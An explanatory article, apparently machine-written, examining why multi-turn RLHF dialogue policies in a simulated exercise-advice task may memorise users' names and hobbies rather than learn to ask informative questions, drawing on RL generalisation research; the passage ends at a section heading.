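# Why RLHF-trained dialogue policies memorise superficial user cues and fail to generalise to unseen users

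## How dialogue policies are trained, and what counts as a new user

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Raters compare replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards replies that the second model rates highly. When researchers apply the method to whole conversations, they treat the chatbot as a *policy*, a rule that chooses the next utterance based on the conversation so far.

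A policy trained in this way can do well with the users it was trained on and markedly worse with new ones. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported such a gap for a model that recommends exercise, in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. They hypothesise that the model had learned to match superficial details of its training users to the recommendation that worked for each. Judging that explanation requires knowing how the training works and what "new user" means.

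### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect preferences between pairs of replies to the same prompt and use them to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its replies score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established the recipe in 2022, used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

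Raters give preferences and the training needs scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two replies' scores into a probability, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula's only inputs are the prompt and the two replies, so it does not include who made the choice.

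The reinforcement learning step then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Developers add this penalty because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and a policy trained only to maximise the score ends up producing replies that score well but that people don't like. The penalty applies to drift of any kind, so it does not single out habits that work only for particular users.

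### From single replies to whole conversations

In standard RLHF, an episode lasts for one reply. The model answers a prompt from a dataset, and a reward model scores the answer. The answer doesn't affect what the user says next, so training provides no evidence that a question helped three turns later.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) extended the method to complete conversations. The feedback is a comparison of two whole conversations that began from the same context. Shani et al. argue that feedback on single turns can mislead. A chatbot that lacks information may do better to ask the user for details than to answer at once, but a rater who sees only that turn cannot tell whether the question was worth asking, because that depends on what the user replies and how the chatbot uses the reply.

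They tested the idea in a task called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher policy explains a topic to a student. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as lectures or hands-on activities, which the teacher doesn't know at the start. No people took part. Google's Gemini wrote sample conversations, a smaller model learned from them to play the student, and Gemini also judged which conversations were better. The student is a *simulated user*, a language model prompted or trained to play a person. With policies of 3 billion parameters, Gemini rated conversations from multi-turn RLHF above those from a single-turn version about 82% of the time. With 770 million parameters, the figure was 55%. Lang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

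When a ten-turn conversation gets a single score at the end, it is hard to tell which turns were responsible for it. The usual remedy is a value model, another network that estimates at each point how much reward is still to come, so that a turn that raises the estimate gets credit. Wan and colleagues still regard such a sparse signal as a main obstacle to personalisation, because it gives the policy little indication of which early turns led to a good outcome.

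Training against simulated users has since become common. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes recent work in which a language model judges each simulated conversation as a whole. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained their own simulator on human conversations, froze it, and then trained agents against it. They had good reason not to use an off-the-shelf assistant as the simulated user, because this can overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of attempts with real users and 82.4–84.4% when leading commercial models played the user.

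### The user as a hidden variable

Wan and colleagues formalise personalised conversation using a *user type*, $u$, a fact about the user that determines which strategy is right for them. A *strategy* is the course of action the policy settles on, such as a recommendation or a teaching style. The user type stays fixed during the conversation, and the policy never observes it. At turn $t$, the policy sees the conversation so far, $s_t$, and chooses an utterance, $a_t$. The reward for that utterance depends on the user type, so it is written $R(s,a \mid u)$.

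The user's replies depend on $u$ as well, which is what makes it possible to learn about them. A *belief*, $b_t(u)$, is a probability distribution over user types after $t$ turns. Each reply updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(u) \propto T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, u)\; b_t(u)$$

Here $T$ is the probability that a user of type $u$ would have replied as this user just did, and the sign $\propto$ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to one. The expected reward of an utterance is then its reward for each type, weighted by how probable that type is:

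$$R^b(s_t, b_t, a_t) = \sum_u b_t(u)\, R(s_t, a_t \mid u)$$

Suppose half of a teacher's students learn best from stories and half from hands-on activities, and a lesson earns a reward of 1 if it suits the student and 0 if it does not. Before the conversation starts, either lesson has an expected reward of 0.5. The teacher asks how the student would like to begin, and the student suggests building a model. If 80% of hands-on learners and 20% of story learners would say that, the teacher's belief that the student is a hands-on learner rises to 0.8, and so does the expected reward of a hands-on lesson. If the teacher had asked for the student's name instead, both kinds of student would have been equally likely to give the same answer, so the belief would have stayed at 0.5.

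Such exact updates are impractical over all the sentences a person might say. Wan and colleagues instead use a *user model*, a separate language model that reads the conversation and estimates the user type. An ordinary policy has no user model. Its input is the whole transcript, which contains everything the belief depends on apart from its starting value, and the policy may or may not learn to estimate the user type from it. The final score rewards the right strategy however the policy arrived at it.

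*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) showed that when an agent trains on a limited number of conditions and then meets new ones, the problem becomes partially observed, even if the agent can see its current state in full. Several rules may fit the training conditions equally well but differ on a new one. A dialogue policy trained on few users is therefore uncertain in two ways. It does not know the current user's type, and its training may not have settled which details reveal a user's type in general.

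### Averaging over users and overfitting to them

A simpler reason personalisation often fails is that the reward does not depend on who is speaking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, most obviously the rater's identity. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Suppose 80% of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and the other 20% badly need to know about it. Each comparison records which reply a student preferred, but not how much it mattered. Replies that omit the grant win 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to omit it, even though mentioning it would do more good overall.

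Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method behaves this way in general. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. More data of the same kind does not solve the problem, because no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

Most RLHF methods still assume one underlying reward function and treat disagreement between raters as noise, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026). According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), methods that accommodate conflicting preferences had not yet reached broadly available models, though researchers have built reward models that differ from user to user.

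Overfitting can happen even when the reward is exactly right for every training user, because the policy can earn that reward through a rule that works only for those users. Averaging gives the low-income student poor advice whether or not she was among the training users, but overfitting shows up only when the policy's results with training users are compared with its results with new ones. Memorising names and hobbies is a form of overfitting, so a reward that respected each user's preferences would not by itself prevent it.

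### New people, new simulators and new details

A *training user* is one the policy interacts with during training, and an *unseen user* is one the researchers exclude from training. The *generalisation gap* is the policy's success rate with training users minus its success rate with unseen users. A policy that finds the right strategy for 90% of training users and 65% of unseen users has a gap of 25 percentage points.

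The measure was in use before dialogue research adopted it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied it to CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels, and found substantial overfitting when agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels and noticeable overfitting even at 16,000. The exercise task of Wan and colleagues has 1,000 simulated users, 800 for training and 200 for evaluation. It isn't obvious that 800 training users is a lot, though users and game levels can't be compared directly.

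*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that one might reasonably choose an algorithm with a lower test score if its generalisation gap is much smaller, because its performance after deployment will be more predictable. But a small gap doesn't by itself make a policy good, since a policy that recommends the same activity to every user also has a gap close to zero.

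Unseen users differ from training users in different ways depending on the experiment. In the exercise task, each user has 20 attributes, five of which determine the correct strategy. Those five allow only 48 combinations, so nearly all of them appear among the 800 training users. The same small model, Gemma 2B, simulates every user, and the same eight strategies cover all of them. The unseen users are therefore new almost entirely in details that shouldn't matter, such as their names and life stories. Phan and colleagues instead test their agents with nine simulators that the agents never trained with, which changes how the user talks and cooperates. A real person differs from the training users both in personal details and in how they talk and cooperate.

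A *cold start* means serving a user about whom the system knows nothing in advance, which is different from serving an unseen user. Every conversation in the exercise task begins as a cold start, even with training users, because the policy receives no profile. In a commercial service, an unseen user might arrive with years of purchase history.

Details that come up in conversation also differ in how useful they are for choosing a strategy. For exercise advice, a bad knee is a *relevant attribute* because it helps determine the right strategy. Gardening is a *proxy*, which is only correlated with something relevant. Gardeners probably like the outdoors more than most people do, but many would rather exercise inside. A full name is an *identifier*, which singles out one training user and doesn't help predict what would suit anyone else. A *shortcut* is a rule that earns reward in training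 by using identifiers or proxies in place of relevant attributes.

A proxy can be useful to a policy that treats it as a hint and keeps asking questions. Wan and colleagues count occupation as relevant to ask about because a person's job gives an idea of their income. Occupation is not among their five deciding attributes, and it is a proxy by the definitions used here.

### RLHF without human raters

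Researchers in this area use the term RLHF loosely. In Education Dialogue, a language model supplied the preferences. The exercise task uses simulated users and has no preferences, ratings or reward model. Instead, a short script checks whether the policy's final recommendation matches the correct strategy for that user. Wan and colleagues still call their baseline "multi-turn RLHF" because it reuses the training pipeline that Lang and colleagues built.

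This kind of experiment cannot establish how a policy trained on real people's ratings would treat new users, but it can rule out two possible causes of the gap in the exercise task. The script's reward is specific to each user and never wrong about the correct strategy, so the gap cannot come from averaging over users or from a badly trained reward model.

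## The experiment that reported the failure

Wan and colleagues posted their work on the exercise task in April 2025, revised it that July and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The revision changed some results, and the figures below are from the revised version.

### A thousand invented users

The policy plays a health adviser and talks with the user for at most six turns. By the end, it has to choose one of eight fitness strategies, and it earns a reward only if the choice is correct. With so few turns, a useless question takes the place of a useful one.

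A fixed rule determines the correct strategy from five attributes, including whether the user has an injury, whether they prefer to be indoors or outdoors, their income level and their personality. The rule does not use the rest of the profile, such as the user's name and hobbies.

Hobbies may be more useful than names, though. The language model that wrote each user's hobbies could see the user's personality, so a hobby may indicate personality, which does affect the strategy. In the terms used earlier, a hobby in this task is a proxy and a full name is an identifier. A sufficiently unusual hobby could be both.

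A policy could master the task by learning the equivalent of a 48-row table, with one row for each combination of the deciding attributes. The 800 training users provide about 17 examples per row on average. A policy could also learn a separate answer for each of the 800 users. Either approach would earn full reward in training, but only the table would help with the 200 users whom Wan and colleagues held out.

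The policy and the simulated users both run on Gemma 2B, which has about two billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots in 2026. A larger policy might ask better questions from the outset, or it might be better at memorising users, and the experiment does not show which effect would be stronger.

### Results with new users

Wan and colleagues measured success on 200 sampled conversations. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned starting model chose the correct strategy in 54.0% of them. After training with the multi-turn RLHF baseline, it did so in 68.5%. A policy that also earned rewards for learning about the user reached 87.5%.

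The results come without error bars, but the sampling error is easy to estimate. If the conversations are independent and the true success rate is $p$, the standard error of a rate measured on $n$ conversations is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the baseline, $p = 0.685$ and $n = 200$ give a standard error of 3.3 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 62% to 75%. The interval for the starting model runs from about 47% to 61%. The baseline improves on the starting model by 14.5 points, give or take 9.

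So the baseline almost certainly got better during reinforcement learning at advising people it had never met. The failure Wan and colleagues reported is that it improved less with new users than with training users.

These intervals cover only random variation in which conversations were sampled. Reinforcement learning results also vary by chance between training runs, so a second run from the same starting model could finish several points higher or lower. The published figures don't measure that variation.

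The way Wan and colleagues chose which models to report is a further complication. Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Wan and colleagues chose among these by validation score, meaning success with users outside the training set. They describe no third group of users, so they appear to have used the same 200 people both to choose the checkpoint and to report its performance.

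The highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If ten equally good checkpoints were each scored on 200 conversations with independent errors, the highest score would exceed the true success rate by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 5 points. The real bias is probably smaller, because checkpoints from the same run tend to succeed and fail with the same users. Any fresh conversations sampled for the final figure would reduce the bias further. Subtracting the full 5 points from the baseline's score would still leave it more than 9 points above the starting model.

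The baseline's 68.5% comes from the checkpoint that did best with held-out users. Choosing a checkpoint this way is a standard defence against overfitting, because researchers can discard later checkpoints that have become too specialised. The 68.5% therefore already reflects some protection against overfitting. A developer who had no held-out users and trained until the reward stopped rising could end up with a worse policy.

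### Training and held-out success drift apart

Wan and colleagues' evidence for overfitting is two curves of success over the course of training, one for training users and one for held-out users. The baseline's curves diverged. The policy kept improving with training users, but much of that improvement did not carry over to held-out users.

A gap at a single point in training would be weaker evidence. Even if a policy were equally good with both groups, success measured on 800 training users and 200 held-out users could easily differ by up to 7 points by chance. The held-out users might also happen to be harder to advise, but that would put their curve lower from the start and keep it there. It would not explain why the gap grows during training.

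The design of the task rules out several other explanations. Held-out users differ from training users almost only in personal details that the rule ignores, and in how those details affect what they say. The policy has therefore already seen the right answers for the same kinds of people during training.

The simulated users have weaknesses, but these are unlikely to explain the gap. *deepmind curio*, a commentary on the work, objects that the simulated users agree with nearly anything the policy suggests. In the exercise task, if the policy says "I expect you'd rather exercise outdoors" and the user agrees, the policy has learned nothing and may recommend the wrong strategy. The script would still mark the recommendation wrong, because it checks the user's profile, not whether the user agreed. Training and held-out users are equally agreeable, so the problem should lower success with both.

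### How far good questions can take a policy

Success with new users depends on what the policy finds out about them. Wan and colleagues published the program that generates their users, so we can calculate the highest success rate that any policy could reach with a given set of facts about a user. The ceilings below come from that calculation, which is not in their paper.

Suppose a policy knows only that a user has an injury and prefers to be indoors. Several strategies may still be possible, depending on the attributes it hasn't asked about. If one of them is correct for 60% of such users, the policy can do no better than to recommend it to all of them and be right 60% of the time. Repeating this for every possible set of answers, and weighting each by how common it is, gives the ceiling:

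$$C(K) = \sum_k P(K=k)\,\max_s P(s \mid K=k)$$

Here $K$ is the set of attributes the policy knows, $k$ is one possible set of values for them, and $s$ is a strategy. With the published generator, the ceilings are approximately as follows.

| What the policy knows about each new user | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% |
| Injury and indoor or outdoor preference | 59% |
| The same, plus income level | 68% |
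| The same, plus personality | 90% |
| All five deciding attributes | 100% |

The increases depend on the order in which the attributes are added. Income level adds 9 points after injury and location, but might add more or less at another stage. The table therefore does not rank the attributes by importance.

The starting model scored 54.0%, far above the 17% a policy could get by giving everyone the most common recommendation, so the model was already learning something about its users and acting on it before reinforcement learning. The baseline's 68.5% is about what a policy could reach if it always learned the user's injury status, location preference and income level but never asked about personality.

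The baseline may not have worked this way. To reach 68% with only those three facts, a policy would have to obtain them in every conversation and always draw the best conclusion, which is a lot to expect of two very small models talking to each other. Other mixtures give the same result. A policy that learned all five attributes for 62% of users and guessed for the rest would also score 68.5%. So would one that always learned about injury and location and learned the other three attributes for 23% of users.

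The ceiling shows how much of a policy's success could come from legitimate use of the answers it gets, which gives a way to detect memorising. Suppose a policy learns about injury, location and income, then asks for the user's name, and succeeds with 90% of its training users. Injury, location and income can account for success with at most about 68% of them. The name plays no part in the rule, so the extra success must come from recognising particular people or from other details they let slip.

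One can also estimate how many people the policy would have to recognise. Let $m$ be the share of training users for whom it has memorised the right answer, $c$ the ceiling for everyone else, and $T$ its success rate in training. Then

$$T \le m + (1-m)c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{T-c}{1-c}$$

With $T = 0.90$ and $c = 0.68$, the policy must have memorised the answers for at least 69% of its training users. The share must be higher if the policy used the three facts imperfectly for the remaining users.

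The 800 training users are a sample, so the best rule based on those three facts might succeed with 71% of them rather than 68%. More importantly, users volunteer other information. Someone who mentions that crowded gyms make them anxious has revealed something about their personality. A fair test would have to calculate the ceiling from everything the user said and compare it with training success at the same checkpoint.

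Hobbies in this task also carry some information about personality, so a policy that has the first three attributes and asks about hobbies has a maximum success rate somewhere between 68% and 90%. A success rate slightly above 68% would therefore not be a sign of memorising.

### Names, hobbies and Khloe

Wan and colleagues counted the attributes their policies asked about. The baseline asked about details such as names and hobbies, while the policies rewarded for learning about the user asked more questions that helped distinguish user types. In both the paper and its project page, they hypothesise that the baseline was "memorizing mappings from superficial user details to specific strategies seen during training". These counts and the diverging curves are the main support for that hypothesis.

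Asking for the user's name is the more suspicious of the two questions. It takes up part of a short conversation, and the answer cannot improve the recommendation for a new user. It could improve the recommendation for a training user if the policy has learned which strategy went with which name. But people also ask for names out of politeness, and a language model trained on human text will have picked up the habit. Reinforcement learning may not have created that habit or taught the policy to use the answer. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also slightly favours keeping the habit.

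Questions about hobbies are even harder to interpret. The researchers consider occupation relevant to ask about because it hints at income. By the same reasoning, hobbies are arguably relevant too, because they hint at personality. A policy that asks about hobbies might be memorising individuals, or it might be asking about personality indirectly.

The paper's appendix includes three sample conversations with a simulated user called Khloe. They show what a conversation in this task looks like, but they can't show how a policy uses the information it gets. Suppose Khloe told a policy that she liked painting, and it then recommended the right strategy. The transcript would be the same whether the policy had inferred that she would be happier exercising alone or had memorised that the painter named Khloe needed strategy four.

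A policy can ask bad questions for reasons unrelated to memorisation. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning that kept opening its questions with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never mentioned. The simulated user accepted these invented preferences, and in the example four of the policy's five questions produced no useful information. Nothing about this pattern suggests that the policy recognised any of its users.

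A policy that uses a turn to ask for the user's name and then ignores the answer learns less about every user, so its success falls with training users and new users alike. Memorising raises success with training users only. The question counts could therefore help explain why the baseline stopped at 68.5%, but the gap between the curves calls for an explanation based on memorisation.

### What the policy might have memorised

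The curves show that the baseline learned something specific to its training users, but not which details it relied on. Names and hobbies are the obvious candidates because the policy asked for them, but each simulated user also has a life story, which the same model retells in each conversation. A distinctive job or turn of phrase could identify a training user just as well.

The policy may have learned false generalisations about small groups rather than recognising individuals. Suppose five training users share a hobby unrelated to which strategy is right for them, and all eight strategies are equally common. By chance, the most frequent strategy among those five will be right for 39% of them on average. A policy that always recommends it to people with that hobby will be right for only 12.5% of new users who share the hobby. For a detail that belongs to one training user, such as a full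 name, the figures are 100% and 12.5%.

Both habits are shortcuts that produce a gap, but they need different remedies. Removing names from the conversations would stop a policy from recognising people by name. It would not correct a false association between potters and a need for a particular kind of exercise. That association would be more likely to fade if the training set included more potters.

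The policy rewarded for learning about its users trained on the same 800 people and had a smaller gap, so a small number of training users does not by itself make severe overfitting inevitable. Its result of 87.5% is also far above the 68% ceiling, so it must have learned something about personality or the remaining deciding attribute. But the extra reward also changed several other things, including the questions it asked and how often it received feedback, so the comparison provides some indirect evidence but can't isolate the effect of names and hobbies.

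A more direct test would swap training users' names and hobbies and leave everything else unchanged. Wan and colleagues do not report giving a training user another person's name, or probing the model's internal activations for signs that it had identified someone. Either experiment could have counted against their hypothesis. If the baseline advised its training users just as well after the swap, it would have to be relying on something other than those details.

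## Why training favours recognising users over asking about them

A correct recommendation earns the same reward whether the policy worked it out from the user's answers or recalled it for that particular person. Because the same 800 users keep coming back during training, recall may be easier to learn. Ordinary training therefore gave the baseline plenty of opportunity to memorise users, though this doesn't prove that it did.

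### What a single update changes

Wan and colleagues train with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992. Once a conversation has a score, a training step moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t \hat r_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the credit that turn $t$ receives. Each term makes the utterance $a_t$ more likely to follow the transcript $s_t$, in proportion to the credit.

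Suppose Khloe, the simulated user from the sample conversations, says she has no injuries, prefers to be indoors and likes baking. The policy correctly recommends a group class at the gym. The update makes that recommendation more likely given the whole transcript, including her name, because the formula contains no information about why the recommendation was right.

Only experience with other users can separate the details that explain why a strategy worked from those that were coincidental. A much simpler policy might score each strategy by adding up one weight for every detail in the transcript. A rewarded conversation would then raise the weights between the chosen strategy and all the details present by the same amount. "Prefers indoors" appears with users who need yoga, a gym discount, home equipment, a personal trainer or a group class, so different users raise its weights for different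 strategies. A full name always appears with the same correct strategy, so no other user's conversations counteract its weight for that strategy.

60% of users prefer to be indoors, while any one name comes up in about one conversation in 800. Widely shared details therefore change the policy sooner, and names start to affect it once it has learned most of what it can from the shared details. This explanation is simplified, because a language model doesn't keep a separate weight for each detail, but it fits curves that diverge during training.

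### Memorising 800 people

Storing the right strategy for every training user takes very little data. Recording which of eight strategies suits a user takes three bits, so 800 users take about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a language model can store by training GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The models retained about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 800 users would occupy fewer than 700 of the policy's two billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower figure of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured just under 0.8 when small models memorised random labels. Even at the lowest of these rates, the 800 users would occupy only about 3,100 parameters.

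These experiments trained models from scratch on the correct outputs. A reward of 1 or 0 is a much weaker training signal, so the figures show that the policy had enough capacity to memorise its users, but not how quickly it could have done so.

Limited capacity can push a model towards general rules. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise examples until their capacity is full, and only then start to replace specifics with reusable patterns. With two billion parameters at 3.6 bits each and nothing else to store, the exercise policy would fill its capacity after 2.4 billion users. The true rule would take up less space than the list of users, at about 144 bits for a 48-row table, but the policy is never short of space, so limited capacity doesn't push it towards the rule.

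Training also repeats each person many times. Wan and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 steps with a batch size of 16. If a batch means 16 conversations, that is up to 480,000 conversations, or 600 per training user. If it means 16 individual turns, the figure is closer to 100 conversations per user. A policy that guesses at random among eight strategies needs eight attempts on average to find the right one for a given user, so most of that user's conversations are left to reinforce it.

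### Why the useful questions are hard to find

The script gives a reward only after the final turn. The training procedure passes that reward back to earlier turns, shrinking it by about 10% per turn, and adds a value model's estimates along the way. In a six-turn conversation that ends well, about 60% of the final reward reaches the opening question, whether the policy asked about injuries or the user's name. Over many conversations, good questions should precede success more often than bad ones, but the policy has to ask them often enough for the difference to show.

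Wan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simplified task, a combinatorial bandit. The policy picks a set of questions and gets one score for the whole set rather than one per question. Order doesn't matter, and the same question always gets the same answer. In one version, the score is the number of useful questions in the set plus noise. In the other, the score is 1 if the set includes every useful question and 0 otherwise.

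With 20 attributes to ask about and five questions per conversation, the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{20}{5} = 15{,}504$$

and only one of them contains all five deciding attributes. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a policy that chose sets at random would succeed about 31 times in 480,000 conversations. Every other set scores zero, so four useful questions out of five look no better than none.

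The exercise task is easier than that. Knowing only a user's injury status and location preference raises the highest possible success rate from 17% to 59%, and the policy can choose each question based on the previous answers. Wan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent to show how well a policy could do. It stops after two questions for anyone with an injury and needs all five only for the about 21% of users whose strategy depends on their motivation. On users from the published generator, it asks an average of 3.3 questions.

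Still, some questions are fully useful only in combination with others. The user's motivation, for example, matters only for choosing between home equipment and a personal trainer. A policy that has the other four facts gains about 10 percentage points from this one, but a policy with no other facts gains only 3 or 4. None of the policies in the experiment learned to ask about motivation.

A policy that has memorised its training users can ask for a name instead of asking all of these questions. Training doesn't have to introduce that question, because the fine-tuned starting model already asked about names and hobbies. Personality would have been a much better topic for new users, worth 22 points to a policy that already has information on injury and location. Wan and colleagues report that the policy with the extra reward learned to ask about personality, while the baseline did not.

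A good question also brings no reward until the policy can use the answer. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because an agent must gather information before it can learn to use it, but can't judge how useful that information is until it uses it well.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found this problem in language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two tasks that required it to gather information, one about a user's preferences and one about a simulated patient's condition. Its reward rose during training, but its questions did not become more informative. When the researchers kept the questions the same but gave the answers to a better reasoner, informative questions correlated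 much more strongly with reward. The questions had been useful, but the model had used the answers too poorly for the reward to reflect this.

In another test, Zou and colleagues replaced everything the patients said with "Unknown". This lowered the model's score from 41.25 to 30.50 before reinforcement learning, but only from 61.00 to 55.50 afterwards. The model had become better at the task while relying less on its patients' answers. It may have learned to reason better from the written description at the start of each case, rather than to recognise patients. The exercise policy gets no such description, so any shortcut it takes has to rely on something in the conversation.

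A policy's own behaviour helps determine what information about users appears in its training transcripts. *Bad Habits* (2023) uses the term *policy confounding* for cases in which an agent's behaviour creates the misleading correlations it then relies on. If a policy opens every conversation by asking for the user's name but never asks about personality, every transcript will contain a name and few will contain anything about personality. The next update can then link names to strategies, but it will have little information about personality to use.

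### When asking looks unnecessary

Even a policy that can ask users about themselves may stop doing so during training, because the answers no longer tell it anything new about its training users. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, looking through the windows would work better unless the robot can read at least 95% of new maps correctly.

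For the exercise policy, asking about injuries and personality is like looking through the windows, and asking for a name is like reading the map. But a map is more useful than a name, because it shows where the otters are even in a new zoo, and a robot trained in enough zoos could learn to read it. A new user's name contains no information about the right strategy, however many users the policy has trained with.

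Ghosh and colleagues formalise the problem by considering every environment $M$ that is consistent with the training data $D$. The best policy for new situations maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward in environment $M$. The agent has to act without knowing which of these environments it is in. They call this problem an *epistemic POMDP*, a decision problem in which the hidden information is what the agent failed to learn in training. Standard reinforcement learning treats the training situations as if they settled the matter, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can do arbitrarily worse than the best one. Encouraging the agent to act more randomly doesn't solve the problem in general.

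The formula gives the expected reward in new situations only if the real environment is drawn from the assumed prior distribution. Nobody can write down such a distribution for human conversation. Pretraining may supply a rough substitute, since a model trained on a great deal of text might already treat names as a poor guide to exercise. The proof therefore shows only that training can go badly wrong in this way. In the researchers' experiments, an agent trained on just 50 mazes got worse at new mazes until it did worse than its random starting policy. The exercise baseline ended well above its starting model, so any overfitting was much milder.

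*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker et al., 2019) describes a failure that looks even more like the one in dialogue. In its example, a system suggests prescriptions based on a patient's symptoms and medical history. If the system can recognise its training patients, it can memorise what each one needs and ignore their histories. It will then prescribe well for those patients but fail to adapt to new ones.

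Researchers found the same behaviour in experiments on *meta-learning*, in which a system learns to adapt to a new task from a few examples. In one experiment, systems learned to predict points on a curve from other points on it. When the researchers added a label identifying the curve, the systems did not use the other points and did badly on new curves. In another experiment, on judging the orientation of 50 objects, systems that memorised the objects had lower training error than systems that used the examples. Weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting, reduced one method's error on new objects only from 8.48 to 6.86. A penalty aimed at memorised information about tasks reduced it to 2.89.

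These experiments were supervised, so the systems received examples and correct answers without having to ask for them. A dialogue policy has to use a turn for every question, so it has even less incentive to gather information about a user it already recognises.

### Irrelevant details and memorised exceptions

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies agents whose training and test situations differ only in irrelevant details. It divides what an agent sees into a part that means the same thing in every level of a game and a part that varies between levels without affecting how the game works. An agent trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* relied heavily on the on-screen timer, which happens to track progress through a level. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, scores on new levels rose by about 10%.

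The exercise task has a similar structure, with names and life stories as the part that varies. For a simple linear control problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random starting point never fully removes the reliance on irrelevant details, so some generalisation gap must remain. The gap also grew as they added more of these details. A language model is not linear and doesn't start from random parameters, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

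One of their results is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the capacity arithmetic, because it shows that a network with more room to memorise doesn't necessarily memorise more. In a test that an agent could pass only by memorising, the smallest of three networks memorised 30 levels and the largest could not memorise even two. All three had fewer than a million parameters, though, and they differed in design as well as size.

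Irrelevant details can do more harm in combination, as Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, showed. In their setup, each input has three parts:

$$x = (x_y,\; \gamma x_a,\; \epsilon)$$

The core feature $x_y$ depends on the correct label. The spurious feature $x_a$ usually agrees with the label in training but is no better than chance in testing. The factor $\gamma$ makes the spurious feature easier to learn than the core feature. The noise $\epsilon$ is different for every example. In dialogue, the core feature corresponds roughly to a relevant attribute, the spurious feature to a proxy, and the noise to an identifier.

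Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. The model learns that feature first and gets those examples right. If there is no noise, the model can fit the exceptions only by using the core feature, so it eventually learns that feature and generalises well. If there is noise, the model can use it to memorise the exceptions. Once it makes no training errors, training no longer pushes it to learn the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove both outcomes for a linear model with two labels and a very large training set. Both proofs assume that the spurious feature is easy enough to learn, and the second also assumes that the noise makes each example distinctive.

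A dialogue policy could learn in the same way. It could use hobbies to choose the right strategy for most training users and names to identify the exceptions. Once it almost always chose the right strategy for these users, updates to that choice would shrink towards zero. The policy would also have a disadvantage that the classifier doesn't, because it sees a user's personality only if it asks or the user volunteers it, while the classifier always sees the core feature.

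The collapse that Bayat and colleagues prove requires a proxy that stops working, but in the exercise task hobbies should be just as informative about held-out users, because the same generator produces them and the training users. If so, a policy that got 90% of users right from their hobbies and memorised the rest would score 100% in training and 90% with new users, with the whole gap due to the users it had memorised.

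### Names, ages and hobbies

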